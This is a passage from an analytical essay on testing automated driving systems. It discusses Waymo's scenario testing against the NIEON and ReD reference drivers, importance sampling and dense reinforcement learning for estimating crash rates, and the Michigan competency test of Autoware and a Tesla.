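Testers can use the result of each run to choose the next, instead of spreading cases evenly. The search software needs a measure of danger, such as the seconds until impact if nobody changes course. When there are only a few parameters, a genetic algorithm can mix values from the most dangerous runs. If one dangerous run had a short gap and another had a van blocking the view, the next might have both. When the software has to choose another vehicle's whole path, testers often use reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to make the situation more dangerous. Both methods can miss the worst case.

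These searches also produce many collisions that are not the ADS's fault. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 crashes from the search tool AV-Fuzzer, in which other vehicles were to blame for 151. They call it a "false rejection" when a system fails a test because of a situation it could not have handled. Searches also find the same failure repeatedly. Another tool, DoppelTest, generated 52 crashes, but only four were distinct. The number of failures a search finds depends on how long it ran and whether anyone removed the duplicates, so it is not a failure rate.

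### Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo used scenario testing before it removed the human driver from its cars in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The program covers emergencies that another road user starts, for example by running a red light. Waymo uses other methods to test for conflicts that the automated driving system starts and for failures such as a broken sensor.

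Waymo's engineers first list combinations of road users, maneuvers, road layouts and traffic controls, then remove those that lie outside the operational design domain (ODD) or cannot lead to a conflict. Next they compare the list with national crash databases and with recordings of human crashes and near misses, and they keep adding situations from Waymo's own test driving. They group the cases by the type of conflict and the other road user. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues explain in *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors* that conflicts in the same group should share the features that affect how avoidable and how severe they are.

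For San Francisco and Phoenix, the team started from its scenarios for Chandler, a Phoenix suburb. Driving data showed that crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler. Scooters and skateboards sped closely past the car 17 times as often in the two new areas as in Chandler. The team added cases in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd or jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

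To create most cases, staff act out the encounter on a closed track, at a safe distance, while a car records it with its sensors. The team can then move the other road users closer or speed them up in simulation until the encounter becomes an emergency. If a case is too dangerous or impractical to stage, the team simulates the sensor data as well. Waymo tests the ADS on all the cases in simulation and can run a new software version through thousands of them in hours.

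The team checks the simulator by repeating about 70 cases on a track with dummy pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as occur on the track. This guards against a simulator that produces too few collisions, but only for targets that a car can safely hit, so it does not check simulated collisions with other cars.

### The NIEON driver and the acceptance rule

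Waymo's reference driver model is NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". No human drives like this all the time, because everyone looks away from the road now and then. NIEON still takes time to react, according to a formula that Waymo's researchers fitted to recordings of human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the first surprising sign of a conflict to when the evidence for it is complete. It is short when a car suddenly swings across the road, and longer when a car gradually drifts out of its lane. Waymo can make the model respond faster or slower by changing *a*. At 30 mph, each extra tenth of a second means the car travels another 1.3 meters before NIEON brakes. Waymo uses a lower value of *a* for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, which makes the standard stricter.

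Waymo then simulates NIEON braking, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, and keeps the best result. A human has to pick one maneuver without knowing how it will turn out, so keeping the best of the three makes NIEON harder to beat.

The team counts collisions, and separately counts those with a substantial risk of serious injury. The threshold is an estimated 5% chance of serious injury for a collision between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The ADS must do at least as well as NIEON on both measures in each group of cases, across all the vehicle cases together, and across all the pedestrian and cyclist cases together. Good results with cars therefore cannot make up for bad results with pedestrians, but within a group, a good result in one case can offset a bad one in another.

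Waymo concentrates on cases that are neither trivial nor impossible for NIEON. To check its selection, the team runs NIEON with several reaction times. If slower versions do not crash significantly more often in a group of cases, that group cannot distinguish good drivers from bad ones, and the team adds cases. The check does not use the ADS's own results, which makes it harder to pick cases that make the system look good.

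The evaluation for San Francisco and Phoenix had over 13,000 cases in 35 groups, and 48% involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The ADS met the rule for both collisions and serious injuries. Kusano and colleagues give no collision counts for the ADS or for NIEON, so readers cannot tell how close the result was.

The paper gives more detail about gaps in the set of cases. The team reviewed 419 road-test events in which a safety driver took over and a simulation showed a collision without the takeover. The set did not cover 106 of them (25%), and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in novel ways. Kusano and colleagues conclude that the set already covered most of what happens on the road, and they added the missing cases. But Waymo had been developing the program for about six years, and the set still missed some of the ways vehicles leave parking spots, which is a common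 event on city streets. A review of newer takeovers would show how much of the gap the additions closed.

### Reconstructed fatal crashes

Waymo has published numbers for a much smaller comparison with NIEON. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used fatal crashes in Chandler between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police records and other evidence, without knowing that Waymo would use the results. The researchers then simulated the ADS in place of one of the drivers. They left out trucks, roads with limits above 45 mph and places that did not match Waymo's map, leaving 72 crashes.

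In 16 of the simulations, another road user created a conflict in which the ADS had to brake or swerve hard. The ADS prevented 12 of the 16 crashes and NIEON prevented 10. The ADS also removed 93% of the serious injury risk and NIEON removed 84%, so the risk remaining with the ADS was less than half of that with NIEON.

A difference of two crashes is weak evidence that the ADS is better. The injury risk was never higher with the ADS than with NIEON, so the ADS must have prevented the same 10 crashes that NIEON did, plus two more. If the two were equally good and differed on two crashes, the ADS would be the one to prevent both a quarter of the time. The result is stronger evidence that the ADS is not much worse than an attentive human in conflicts like these, at least in Waymo's simulator.

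The comparison also leaves out much of what the ADS did well. Scanlon and colleagues report that the ADS avoided 32 of the 39 crashes (82%) in which it replaced the driver who had to respond. It braked hard or swerved to avoid 12 of these, so it avoided the other 20 by driving in a way that kept the emergency from arising. NIEON takes over only when the conflict begins, at whatever speed and position the ADS has reached, so the comparison gives the ADS no credit for careful driving beforehand. It would not penalize careless driving either. If the ADS approached a blind corner too fast, NIEON would have to brake from the same speed and might crash too.

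### ReD, a more realistic driver

In June 2026, Waymo introduced a reference driver model called ReD (Reference Driver). NIEON mainly predicts when a human would react, and people have to mark the start and end of each surprising event by hand. ReD doesn't need this marking. It also simulates how a driver would brake and steer, and revises the response as the situation changes. Waymo says ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates trouble and avoids the conflict altogether. If so, it could fill this gap in NIEON.

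The research behind it comes from Waymo and Delft University of Technology. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) bases the model on active inference, a neuroscience theory that people act to keep surprise low. The simulated driver predicts several paths that another car might take and gives more weight to those that obey traffic rules. Surprise builds up as the current plan looks less suitable. When surprise reaches a threshold, the model makes a new plan, and it can do this several times during one emergency.

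The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behavior in two kinds of emergency, one where a car ahead brakes suddenly and one where an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it, with the same settings, on a third kind, where a car turns right into the driver's path without yielding. The model's typical reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. Like the people, the model avoided most collisions when the other car started from a standstill and often crashed when the other car never stopped. This is good evidence that the model carries over to a new situation, although each test involved only one other vehicle, which did not react to the driver.

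However, a realistic model of a human driver is not always a demanding standard. When the oncoming car headed straight for the driver at a medium angle, most people crashed, and so did the model in 82% of runs. When the model could evaluate ten times as many possible maneuvers, it crashed in 52%. An ADS that crashed in 70% of such runs would be safer than the first version of the model but less safe than the second.

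### When the developer sets the test

Waymo picked the cases, built the reference driver, set the pass mark and ran the test. Some of its choices made the test harder, such as giving NIEON the best of three maneuvers. But the result depends on these choices, and an outsider cannot easily redo the test with different ones. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) finds that the share of collisions counted as preventable depends strongly on the driver model. Whoever sets the model's reaction time therefore strongly influences which crashes count against the ADS.

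A system may also become tuned to its test cases. Kusano and colleagues mention that developers can use the same set to try out individual software changes. This is sensible, but a system improved repeatedly on one set of cases will probably do better on them than on equally hard cases it has never met. Euro NCAP has the same problem with cars that manufacturers tune to its published tests. Thirteen thousand cases are much harder to tune for than a few dozen, and adding new cases from the road also helps. A stronger safeguard would be a secret set of cases held by an independent tester, who could also run a separate exam such as the competency test that Liu and colleagues propose.

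Waymo has published the research code for its active inference model under a license that allows noncommercial use. Researchers can now examine how the modeled driver behaves, but they would still need the test cases and the ADS's results to check whether the ADS passed.

### Residual risk and the missing stopping rule

Even an independent tester with perfect cases would have to decide when to stop. A team might stop when it has covered its list, when a month has passed without a new failure, or when the release date arrives. Zhao and colleagues say current practice has no principled rule for stopping. They argue that the decision should depend on how much residual risk is acceptable, but scenario tests alone do not measure that risk.

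The missing quantity is the probability of failure per scenario (pfs), the share of traffic in which the system fails. If testers divide traffic into n types of scenario, its integral becomes a sum:

pfs = θ₁ · Op₁ + θ₂ · Op₂ + … + θₙ · Opₙ

Here θ is the chance of failure when a given type occurs, and Op is that type's share of traffic. A scenario test can help estimate each θ if the cases within a type resemble those on the road. The shares have to come from driving data. The figures in this example are made up:

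| Type of scenario | Share of traffic | Failures per million when it occurs | Contribution to failures per million scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine driving | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Cut-ins | 9.89% | 10 | 1.0 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Types that nobody listed | 0.01% | Unknown | Unknown |

The first three rows add up to about 2.9 failures per million scenarios. The unlisted scenarios add only 0.1 if the system fails in one in 1,000 of them, but they add 10 if it fails in one in 10, which makes the total more than four times as high. More tests of the listed types cannot show which failure rate is correct. The 106 uncovered events in Waymo's review matter because they show that a large, carefully built set can still leave a sizable number of scenarios unlisted.

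Waymo does not weight its cases by frequency, and Kusano and colleagues state that the program is not meant to estimate a crash rate. Without weights, a system can crash less often than NIEON in the test but more often on the road. Suppose that, in one group, NIEON crashes in 10 cases that each occur once per 100 million miles, and the ADS crashes in five others that each occur once per million miles. The ADS has half as many collisions in the test, so it passes, but it would crash 50 times as often in traffic.

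### Fixing more faults can lower risk less

Fault counts are misleading for the same reason. Suppose a system fails in 10 of every million scenarios. Scenario tests reveal 50 faults in unusual situations, such as an overturned trailer on a bridge, and each fault causes one failure per billion scenarios. Road driving reveals only two faults, both in everyday situations such as a car leaving a parking space, and each causes two failures per million. Fixing all 50 unusual faults lowers the failure rate from 10 per million to 9.95, while fixing only the two everyday faults lowers it to 6.

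This does not mean that road driving is always better at reducing risk. Zhao and colleagues compare the two methods with a simple model from software testing, in which the system has one fault and engineers fix it completely if any test reveals it. If the fault causes failures in a share q of traffic, then t random scenarios from the road will miss it with probability (1 − q)ᵗ. The expected failure rate afterwards is

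q · (1 − q)ᵗ

For scenario testing, the chance of missing the fault depends on how many tests each type of scenario gets and how often a test of that type reveals the fault. If every test has the same chance d of revealing the fault, whatever the scenario type, the expected failure rate is q · (1 − d)ᵗ. Scenario testing is then better only if d is greater than q, meaning the chosen cases trigger the fault more often than ordinary traffic does. Testers usually hope for this when they pick difficult cases, but they do not always achieve it.

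The outcome can go either way when the fault affects only one type of scenario. Suppose there are 20 types and 2,000 tests, and the fault causes a failure in one in 1,000 scenarios of its type. A scenario program that divides its tests equally gives that type 100 tests and has about a 10% chance of finding the fault. The chance for road driving depends on how common the type is:

| Share of traffic that belongs to the faulty type | Chance that 2,000 road scenarios reveal the fault | Chance that 2,000 scenario tests reveal it |
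|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 63% | 10% |

If the faulty type makes up one-twentieth of traffic, both methods test it 100 times. Scenario testing tests it more often than road driving if it is rarer than that, and less often if it is more common. A team cannot know in advance which applies, because it does not know where the remaining faults are, and this is a reason to use both methods.

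### Passing hard cases and failing easy ones

Testers avoid many runs by assuming that a system is rational in Li and colleagues' sense, so that if it passes a hard case, it will also pass easier ones. In the simulated tests of eight open autopilots, each had to merge, change lanes or cross an intersection while another vehicle approached with priority and a third was stopped farther along the autopilot's route. The researchers varied the distances to both vehicles, and larger distances made the task easier.

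Five of the eight systems passed a hard case but failed an easier one in at least one type of scenario. Apollo, the system from the GoMentum experiment, failed this way in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. All four autopilots built on neural networks did too, in 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests in the affected scenarios. These percentages are small, but the failures occur in cases that a tester would skip as too easy.

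The autopilots also braked inconsistently. Apollo needed 26 meters more to stop when it began braking at 27.5 meters per second than it did after slowing to that speed from 30 meters per second (67 mph). A tester who had seen it stop safely from the higher speed could not assume that it would stop in time from the lower one. Seven of the eight autopilots had this problem with braking, and all eight had a similar one with acceleration.

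These findings matter for Waymo's method because it leaves out most of the very easy cases. Kusano and colleagues justify this partly by arguing that the ADS and NIEON would both avoid a collision in them. That holds if the ADS drives consistently. If it has odd failures in situations that any attentive human would handle, it would do worse than NIEON in those situations, and the test contains few of them. Waymo relies on other methods to catch such failures.

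Li and colleagues recommend using short tests for which the tester can calculate that a safe response exists, and designing autopilots to behave consistently. They concede that it is hard to imagine how to guarantee consistent behavior in a system that is one large neural network. They also criticize mileage as a measure of safety, because a car can follow another vehicle on a highway for long distances without facing a conflict.

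### Replies open to defenders

Waymo's main answer is that it never relied on scenario tests alone. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) presents collision avoidance testing as one program among several. Another program, simulated deployment, runs new software through recordings of everyday traffic. This samples common situations roughly as often as they occur, so it can find everyday faults that a list of emergencies may miss. The reply is fair, but it means that a pass in the scenario program cannot by itself support a claim about the crash rate.

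Defenders can also object that Zhao and colleagues give both methods the same number of tests. Scenario tests in a simulator are far cheaper than road miles, so a developer can run many more of them. In the example with 20 types, 60,000 scenario tests would have a 95% chance of finding the fault. Even a fault that appears once per billion scenarios may deserve attention if it kills someone each time, and a developer who waits for it to appear on the road will learn of it too late. But simulated tests can find a fault only if the simulator reproduces it, and Zhao and colleagues propose a separate check that simulated and real failure rates agree.

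A developer could choose to add the missing weights, and Waymo has recorded a great deal of traffic from which it could estimate the frequencies. The estimates would be least reliable for the rarest types, which often matter most.

Software versions are also easier to compare with a fixed set of cases than with a search. If the search picks new cases for each version, a change in the number of collisions may reflect the cases and not the software. With a fixed set, Kusano and colleagues could trace a worse result in one group of pedestrian cases to a version that braked earlier and harder instead of passing close by. They judged the new behavior more cautious, although it led to more simulated collisions, and the ADS still met the rule. Using a reference driver also avoids much of the false rejection problem, because a crash that NIEON cannot avoid does not count against the ADS.

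Li and colleagues found inconsistent driving in open autopilots, not in Waymo's system, and some of those autopilots drove poorly in general. Three of the eight never completed a lane change in any test. A commercial system that has driven millions of miles may well be more consistent. Its developer could check by running slightly easier versions of cases the system has already passed.

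## Estimating a crash rate in simulated traffic

Calculating a crash rate from test results requires knowing how often each scenario occurs, which a list of test scenarios does not include. One way to supply those frequencies is to simulate the traffic of a whole area. The automated driving system (ADS) makes complete trips among simulated drivers, who cut in, run red lights and brake suddenly at rates determined by the traffic model. If the simulated drivers behave like real ones, crashes per simulated mile are an estimate of crashes per real mile.

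### Building traffic from recorded driving

Researchers start with recordings of people driving. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles, gets some of its data from sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit, which record each road user's speed and direction. From such recordings, researchers calculate how often drivers take each action in a given situation. In a made-up example, a driver 20 meters behind a slower car might brake gently 70% of the time and change lanes 2% of the time. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes traffic built this way from two Michigan recording programs, with separate statistics for free driving, following another car and cutting in. Every tenth of a second, the simulator selects each vehicle's next action at random, using these probabilities.

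Ordinary traffic simulators are unsuitable because their drivers don't crash. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) compares SUMO, a standard simulator, with simulated traffic based on recordings. The same simple model of an automated car drove 5 million runs of 400 meters, or about 1.2 million miles, in each simulation. It crashed 276 times in the traffic based on recordings and never in SUMO. The SUMO result doesn't measure the car's safety, since SUMO's designers intended its traffic to be free of accidents.

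Recordings of normal driving contain very few crashes, so a model fitted to them may get the crash rate wrong. Liu and colleagues, whose Michigan study appeared in two parts in October 2026, add human errors to the simulation to correct for this. At each time step, every simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The lapse usually has no effect, but sometimes the driver cuts in dangerously or fails to yield at a roundabout. The researchers repeatedly adjust the probabilities of the different errors and rerun the simulation until the mix of crashes resembles the one in real crash records.

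Simulated traffic, like real traffic, is mostly uneventful. The human crash rate in the Michigan study is 3 per million miles, so a car that drove as well as the average person would cover about 333,000 simulated miles between crashes. Almost all of those miles would provide no information about when it crashes. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 190 million runs of 400 meters, about 47 million miles, to estimate one simulated car's crash rate on a highway to within 30%.

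### Importance sampling

Testers can avoid most of this driving by making dangerous events more common than they are in reality and correcting the result afterwards. This is importance sampling, and the estimate is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ W(xᵢ) · I(xᵢ), where W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

Here n is the number of runs, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the probability of run x in natural traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the altered traffic. The weight W corrects for the difference between these probabilities. If the tester made an event a thousand times as likely, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

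Suppose that a dangerous cut-in has a natural chance of 1 in 100,000 per mile, and the tester raises this to 1 in 10. The tester then gives every result involving the cut-in a weight of 1/10,000. In 10,000 test miles the car meets about 1,000 cut-ins, and if it crashes in 5% of them, it has 50 crashes. These count as 50/10,000, or 0.005 of a crash, and dividing by the 10,000 miles gives 5 crashes in 10 million miles. Multiplying the natural chance of 1 in 100,000 by 5% gives the same rate. In unaltered traffic, the car would have to drive 100 million miles to have the same 50 crashes.

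Miles without a cut-in also need a correction. Their share of the miles has fallen from nearly 100% to 90%, so their results get a weight of about 1.11.

The weights are harder to manage over a long run because the ratios for all the time steps multiply. One overtaking test in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation* covers 20 seconds of driving, with 201 steps and more than 1,400 variables. If a tester changed the probability of each step's outcome by 10% over 200 steps, the weight of the run could change by a factor of 190 million. A few runs with enormous weights would dominate the estimate, and a second test could give a very different answer.

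The Michigan researchers keep the weights under control by changing as little as possible. At each step, the software calculates how likely each nearby vehicle is to make a dangerous move and how likely that move is to cause a crash. It alters the behavior of only the vehicle with the highest combined figure, and only when a crash is possible. In a May 2025 version of the study, the software multiplies the probability of the dangerous move by 3,000, but never raises it above 10% at an intersection or 1% elsewhere. A natural chance of 1 in 100,000 would rise to 3% at an intersection, with a weight of 1/3,000, and to 1% at a roundabout, with a weight of 1/1,000.

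### Dense reinforcement learning

A fixed rule like this is simple, but it may not intervene at the best moments. Feng, Sun and colleagues instead trained a neural network to decide when to intervene. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this because of the curse of rarity.

They solved this by deleting every moment except the critical ones, when a crash could follow within about a second. The software joins the critical moments together as if they had happened in succession. The network learns only from this shortened record, which is why they call the method dense reinforcement learning.

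The first test used the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible, with the network controlling the eight vehicles nearest the test car. The method discarded 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. The dense version learned to cause crashes, while the ordinary version, trained on everything, made no progress. In one crash caused by the dense version, a vehicle cut in from the right and made the test car brake. Nearly three seconds later, another vehicle, behind the test car on the right, changed lanes into it. Ordinary training would have had to connect those two moves across 28 unimportant time steps.

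The test that causes the most crashes is not the best one for estimating a crash rate. For that task, the researchers had the network set only how often the most threatening vehicle made its dangerous move. They penalized it for every crash that carried a large weight, since such crashes make the estimate unreliable. When they trained the network on traffic it was generating, crashes became more frequent, but the estimated crash rate was too low. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy.

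The main check used 234 million runs in natural traffic and about 3 million in altered traffic. The test car crashed in 1 of every 6.3 million natural runs and 1 of every 310 altered ones. After reweighting, the two estimates agreed within the precision of the test, including for each type of crash and for impact speed. Reaching 30% precision required about 91,000 altered runs or 190 million natural ones, about 2,100 times as many.

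Feng and colleagues report an overall speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The top of that range comes from tests in which a real car reacted to simulated vehicles on two tracks. The crash-rate estimate reached the target precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas natural traffic would have required more than 20 million. Nobody could run 20 million track tests to check the estimates, so the direct evidence that the reweighting works comes from the simulations.

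That evidence is good, but it concerns only the mathematics. Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that the altered traffic gives the same crash rate, on average, as the natural simulated traffic. The evidence doesn't show whether the natural simulated traffic gives the same crash rate as a real road.

### The Michigan competency test

Liu and colleagues applied this method to Autoware.Universe, a complete open-source driving system, after putting it through their Behavioral Competency Test. Autoware.Universe is the latest version of Autoware, which many researchers use because they cannot access commercial systems. The competency test covered 14 skills, including responding to a cut-in, turning left across oncoming traffic and stopping for a traffic light. The crash types these skills represent accounted for 63.3% of reported crashes in the county around Ann Arbor in 2021.

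For every skill except obeying a traffic light and driving around a badly parked vehicle, the researchers ranked situations by how hard the car would have to brake, accelerate or swerve to avoid a collision. They based the boundaries on recorded human driving, including 11,701 cut-ins for the cut-in test:

| Risk level of a cut-in | Braking needed to avoid a collision | Used in the test |
|---|---|---|
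| Trivial | Up to 0.27 m/s² | No |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 m/s² | Yes |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 m/s² | Yes |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 m/s² | Yes |
| Infeasible | More than 7.06 m/s², about the limit on a dry road | No |

They then chose 783 cases across the 14 skills and ran each one three times. Where they had ranked the situations by risk, they sampled most densely at the high-risk end. The car failed a skill if it collided in any run for that skill.

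Testers add cases until the calculated confidence that no failure remains reaches 95%. Each case the car passes counts as evidence about similar cases, over a wide range of conditions if the case was easy and a narrow range if it was hard. In their cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. This assumes a kind of consistency that Li and colleagues found lacking in most of the eight open autopilots they tested. If the assumption is wrong, passing 36 cut-in cases proves much less. Treated as a random sample, those cases would show with 95% confidence only that the car fails at most about 8% of such cases.

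Liu and colleagues report that Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. It had no collisions when it responded to a cut-in, followed another car, met a vehicle drifting over from a lane in the same direction, stopped for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, drove around a badly parked vehicle or obeyed a traffic light. It failed the other eight:

| Skill | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
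| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the car's lane | 51 | 71% |
| Vehicle turns left across the car's path | 99 | 56% |
| Vehicle enters a roundabout in front of the car | 74 | 46% |
| Car turns right as another vehicle crosses | 37 | 32% |
| Car enters a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Vehicle turns right into the car's path | 72 | 3% |
| Car turns left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |

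A score of 6 out of 14 doesn't distinguish a skill with collisions in 3% of runs from one with collisions in 79%. Some passes also involved poor driving. The car overreacted to a vehicle cutting in during 81% of runs, which could cause the driver behind to hit it. When a vehicle drifted over from the next lane, the car left so little room in 51% of runs that the researchers classed its driving as aggressive.

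The May 2025 version of the study also reports 6 passes out of 14, but not the same six. Autoware failed the cut-in test and the test with a vehicle drifting over from the next lane, and passed the left turn and the roundabout entry. The October 2026 results reverse all four verdicts. In the test where a vehicle turns right into Autoware's path, collisions fell from 39 of 72 cases in the earlier version to 6 of 216 runs in the later one. Some of the test sets changed between versions, which may explain part of the difference. But with four of 14 verdicts reversed, the method is not yet stable enough for a regulator to use in licensing a car.

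### Autoware's estimated crash rate

In the second test, the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, including its traffic lights, roundabouts and main road. Conditions were mild, with a 30 mph speed limit, daylight, and sunny or cloudy weather. From about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing, the researchers estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million miles.

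*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much of the same team, introduces the traffic simulator used in the Michigan study. It reports 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware, about 2,000 times the human rate. More than half of the difference between this ratio and the Michigan study's comes from the human crash rate, which is 1.86 per million miles in *TeraSim* and 3 in the Michigan study. The lower figure is close to the national count of police-reported crashes per mile. The higher figure is closer to the count of vehicles in crashes, which is the fairer comparison for a single car.

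Either way, Autoware's simulated crash rate is so high that errors in the simulation hardly matter. If that rate were ten times too high, the system would still crash 100 times as often as human drivers. For a system that crashes about as often as human drivers, even a twofold error could change whether it appears safer or more dangerous than they are. So the method is already accurate enough to reject a very poor system, but approving a good one requires a much more accurate simulator.

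The laps also exposed specific faults, and Liu and colleagues describe three. In one, Autoware would change its path in a small roundabout to make room for a vehicle edging in, then freeze. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other, so a tester with a fixed list of cases could easily have missed it. The researchers reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

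When it had the right of way, Autoware also didn't slow down for an aggressive driver entering a roundabout until that driver was already in its path, which led to several crashes. The same weakness had appeared in the competency test, with collisions in 46% of runs.

The third fault was a mistaken prediction. While turning left on a green light, the car stopped in the middle of the intersection because it expected a vehicle on the cross street to run a red light. Its prediction software did not account for traffic lights, a limitation already listed in the Autoware manual.

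Sun and colleagues describe another crash that followed from two unlikely events in a row. A vehicle cut in, and Autoware braked to a complete stop, then pulled away so slowly that an inattentive driver behind ran into it. The other driver was mostly to blame, but a car that recovered faster might have avoided the collision. Autoware would have passed a scenario test that ended once the cut-in was over.

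The crash rate leaves out some of these problems. According to the May 2025 version, the researchers excluded laps on which the simulation or the car behaved abnormally, for example when the car got stuck. This keeps simulator glitches from distorting the estimate, but it also excludes cases where the car freezes in a roundabout, even though a stationary car on a real road can cause a crash behind it.

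### Ten track runs with a Tesla

The Michigan team also tried both tests on a real track. For the competency test, they used a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5, a driver assistance system. They tested two of the 14 skills, responding to a vehicle that turns left across the car's path and to a child who steps into the road away from a crosswalk. A dummy vehicle and a dummy child rode on low robotic platforms, which adjusted their movements to the Tesla's position so that each case began with the intended distance and speed. The Tesla drove at about 20 mph and passed all ten cases, five for each skill, with each skill tested at every risk level.

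Liu and colleagues present this as a demonstration that outsiders can test a commercial car without access to its software. They say limited resources ruled out comprehensive testing. They also write that the runs demonstrate the car's competence in these situations, but ten runs are too few to support that claim. Five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The simulated tests of the same two skills used 99 and 33 cases, each run three times, so the Tesla's two passes do not meet the standard the researchers applied to Autoware.

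The runs do suggest that the Tesla was better than Autoware at these two tasks. A car that collided as often as Autoware did in simulation would have had less than a 2% chance of completing five runs with the turning vehicle without a collision, and a far smaller chance with the pedestrian. But the cases were not identical, and the Tesla was a real car while Autoware drove a simulated one.

The trial did not test the other 12 skills, or driving in rain, fog, darkness or at higher speeds. The researchers also did not estimate a crash rate for the Tesla. The results were already in the May 2025 version of the study, so the software tested is at least a year and a half old.

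For the Driving Intelligence Test, a real Lincoln running Autoware drove around the empty track while the researchers fed simulated traffic into its software. The car crashed into simulated vehicles in several ways, including once when one of them ran a red light. This setup uses real steering, brakes and tires instead of simulated ones. It does not test the sensors, because the researchers gave the software the exact position of every vehicle.

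### Crash statistics as validation

To show that their simulated traffic is realistic, Liu and colleagues mainly compare its crash rate with the real one. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the mix of crash types closely resembled Ann Arbor's. However, the researchers had already adjusted the simulated drivers' errors to match crash statistics. The close match shows that this adjustment worked, but it is weak evidence that the simulated drivers make the same mistakes as real ones, because different mistakes can produce the same statistics.

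For example, drivers might run red lights at a steady speed because they have not noticed them, or they might accelerate to get through before the light changes. A modeler could adjust either version to produce the right number of side-on crashes. If an ADS can avoid 90% of the steady drivers but only 50% of the accelerating ones, its estimated rate for these crashes would be five times as high in the second simulation, although both match the crash records equally well.

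A tougher check would compare the simulation with data not used to build it. Researchers could adjust the errors with records from one city and then predict crashes in another, or compare how narrowly drivers miss each other in the simulation and on real roads. Mcity is a closed test site, so it has no public traffic or crash record to compare with the simulation. Liu and colleagues also had no real data to check the simulated traffic's density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

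Ordinary drivers' behavior is even less certain when they share the road with an automated car. They may follow it more closely, cut in front of it because they expect it to yield, or fail to anticipate its sudden stops. Crash records from before such cars were common can't show how often this happens.

The traffic is also less closely based on recordings than its name, the "naturalistic driving environment", suggests. According to the May 2025 version, the researchers took the car-following settings from studies of recorded American driving but used SUMO's default settings for lane changes. They note that a model learned from data could replace these parts.

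### Perfect sensors and missing hazards

In both the simulated laps and the track laps, Autoware received the true positions of all other road users, so it could not overlook a pedestrian or misjudge a distance. The estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles therefore reflects its driving decisions but not errors in perception. With real sensors, it would probably crash more often. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that their small robot car's failures disappeared when they gave it the true positions of obstacles.

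Feeding in the true positions also works only for systems that have separate sensing software. A single neural network that turns camera images into steering commands has nowhere to insert those positions. Liu and colleagues say testing such systems would require realistic simulated sensor data, and they name NVIDIA's simulation software as a possible source.

Feng and colleagues also left out bad weather, modeling only the road layout and the other vehicles. They suggested that researchers could add weather by collecting enough recordings of it. That would be a large task, since weather affects sensors, tires and drivers all at once.

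Importance sampling cannot make up for a hazard that the model lacks, because it multiplies the probability of a dangerous event, and a probability of zero stays zero even when multiplied by 3,000. If no simulated load ever falls off a truck, the simulation cannot show how the car responds to one. A longer test makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate still omits those crashes.

Hazards that are in the simulation can also go unnoticed if the method does not make them more common. The Michigan software uses a model of a human driver to predict which moves by other vehicles are dangerous, but an ADS may crash where a human would not. Suppose that, once per million miles, it drives into a parked trailer because of a fault unrelated to the surrounding traffic. The software would not make this more frequent, so a test of 10,000 miles has only a 1% chance of including it. The other 99%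 of tests would underestimate the crash rate, while a test that included one such crash would count it at full weight and make the fault appear 100 times as common as it is. The average over many tests would be correct, but a developer usually runs only one.

### Risk Estimation Fidelity

Simulation fidelity, meaning how closely simulated results match what the same vehicle would do in the real world, has no single measure. Researchers have compared individual images, driving paths and whole datasets. For a safety claim, what matters most is whether the simulator gives the right failure rate. Zhao and colleagues propose to measure this directly with Risk Estimation Fidelity, or REF. A simulator meets the standard if

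Pr(|θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

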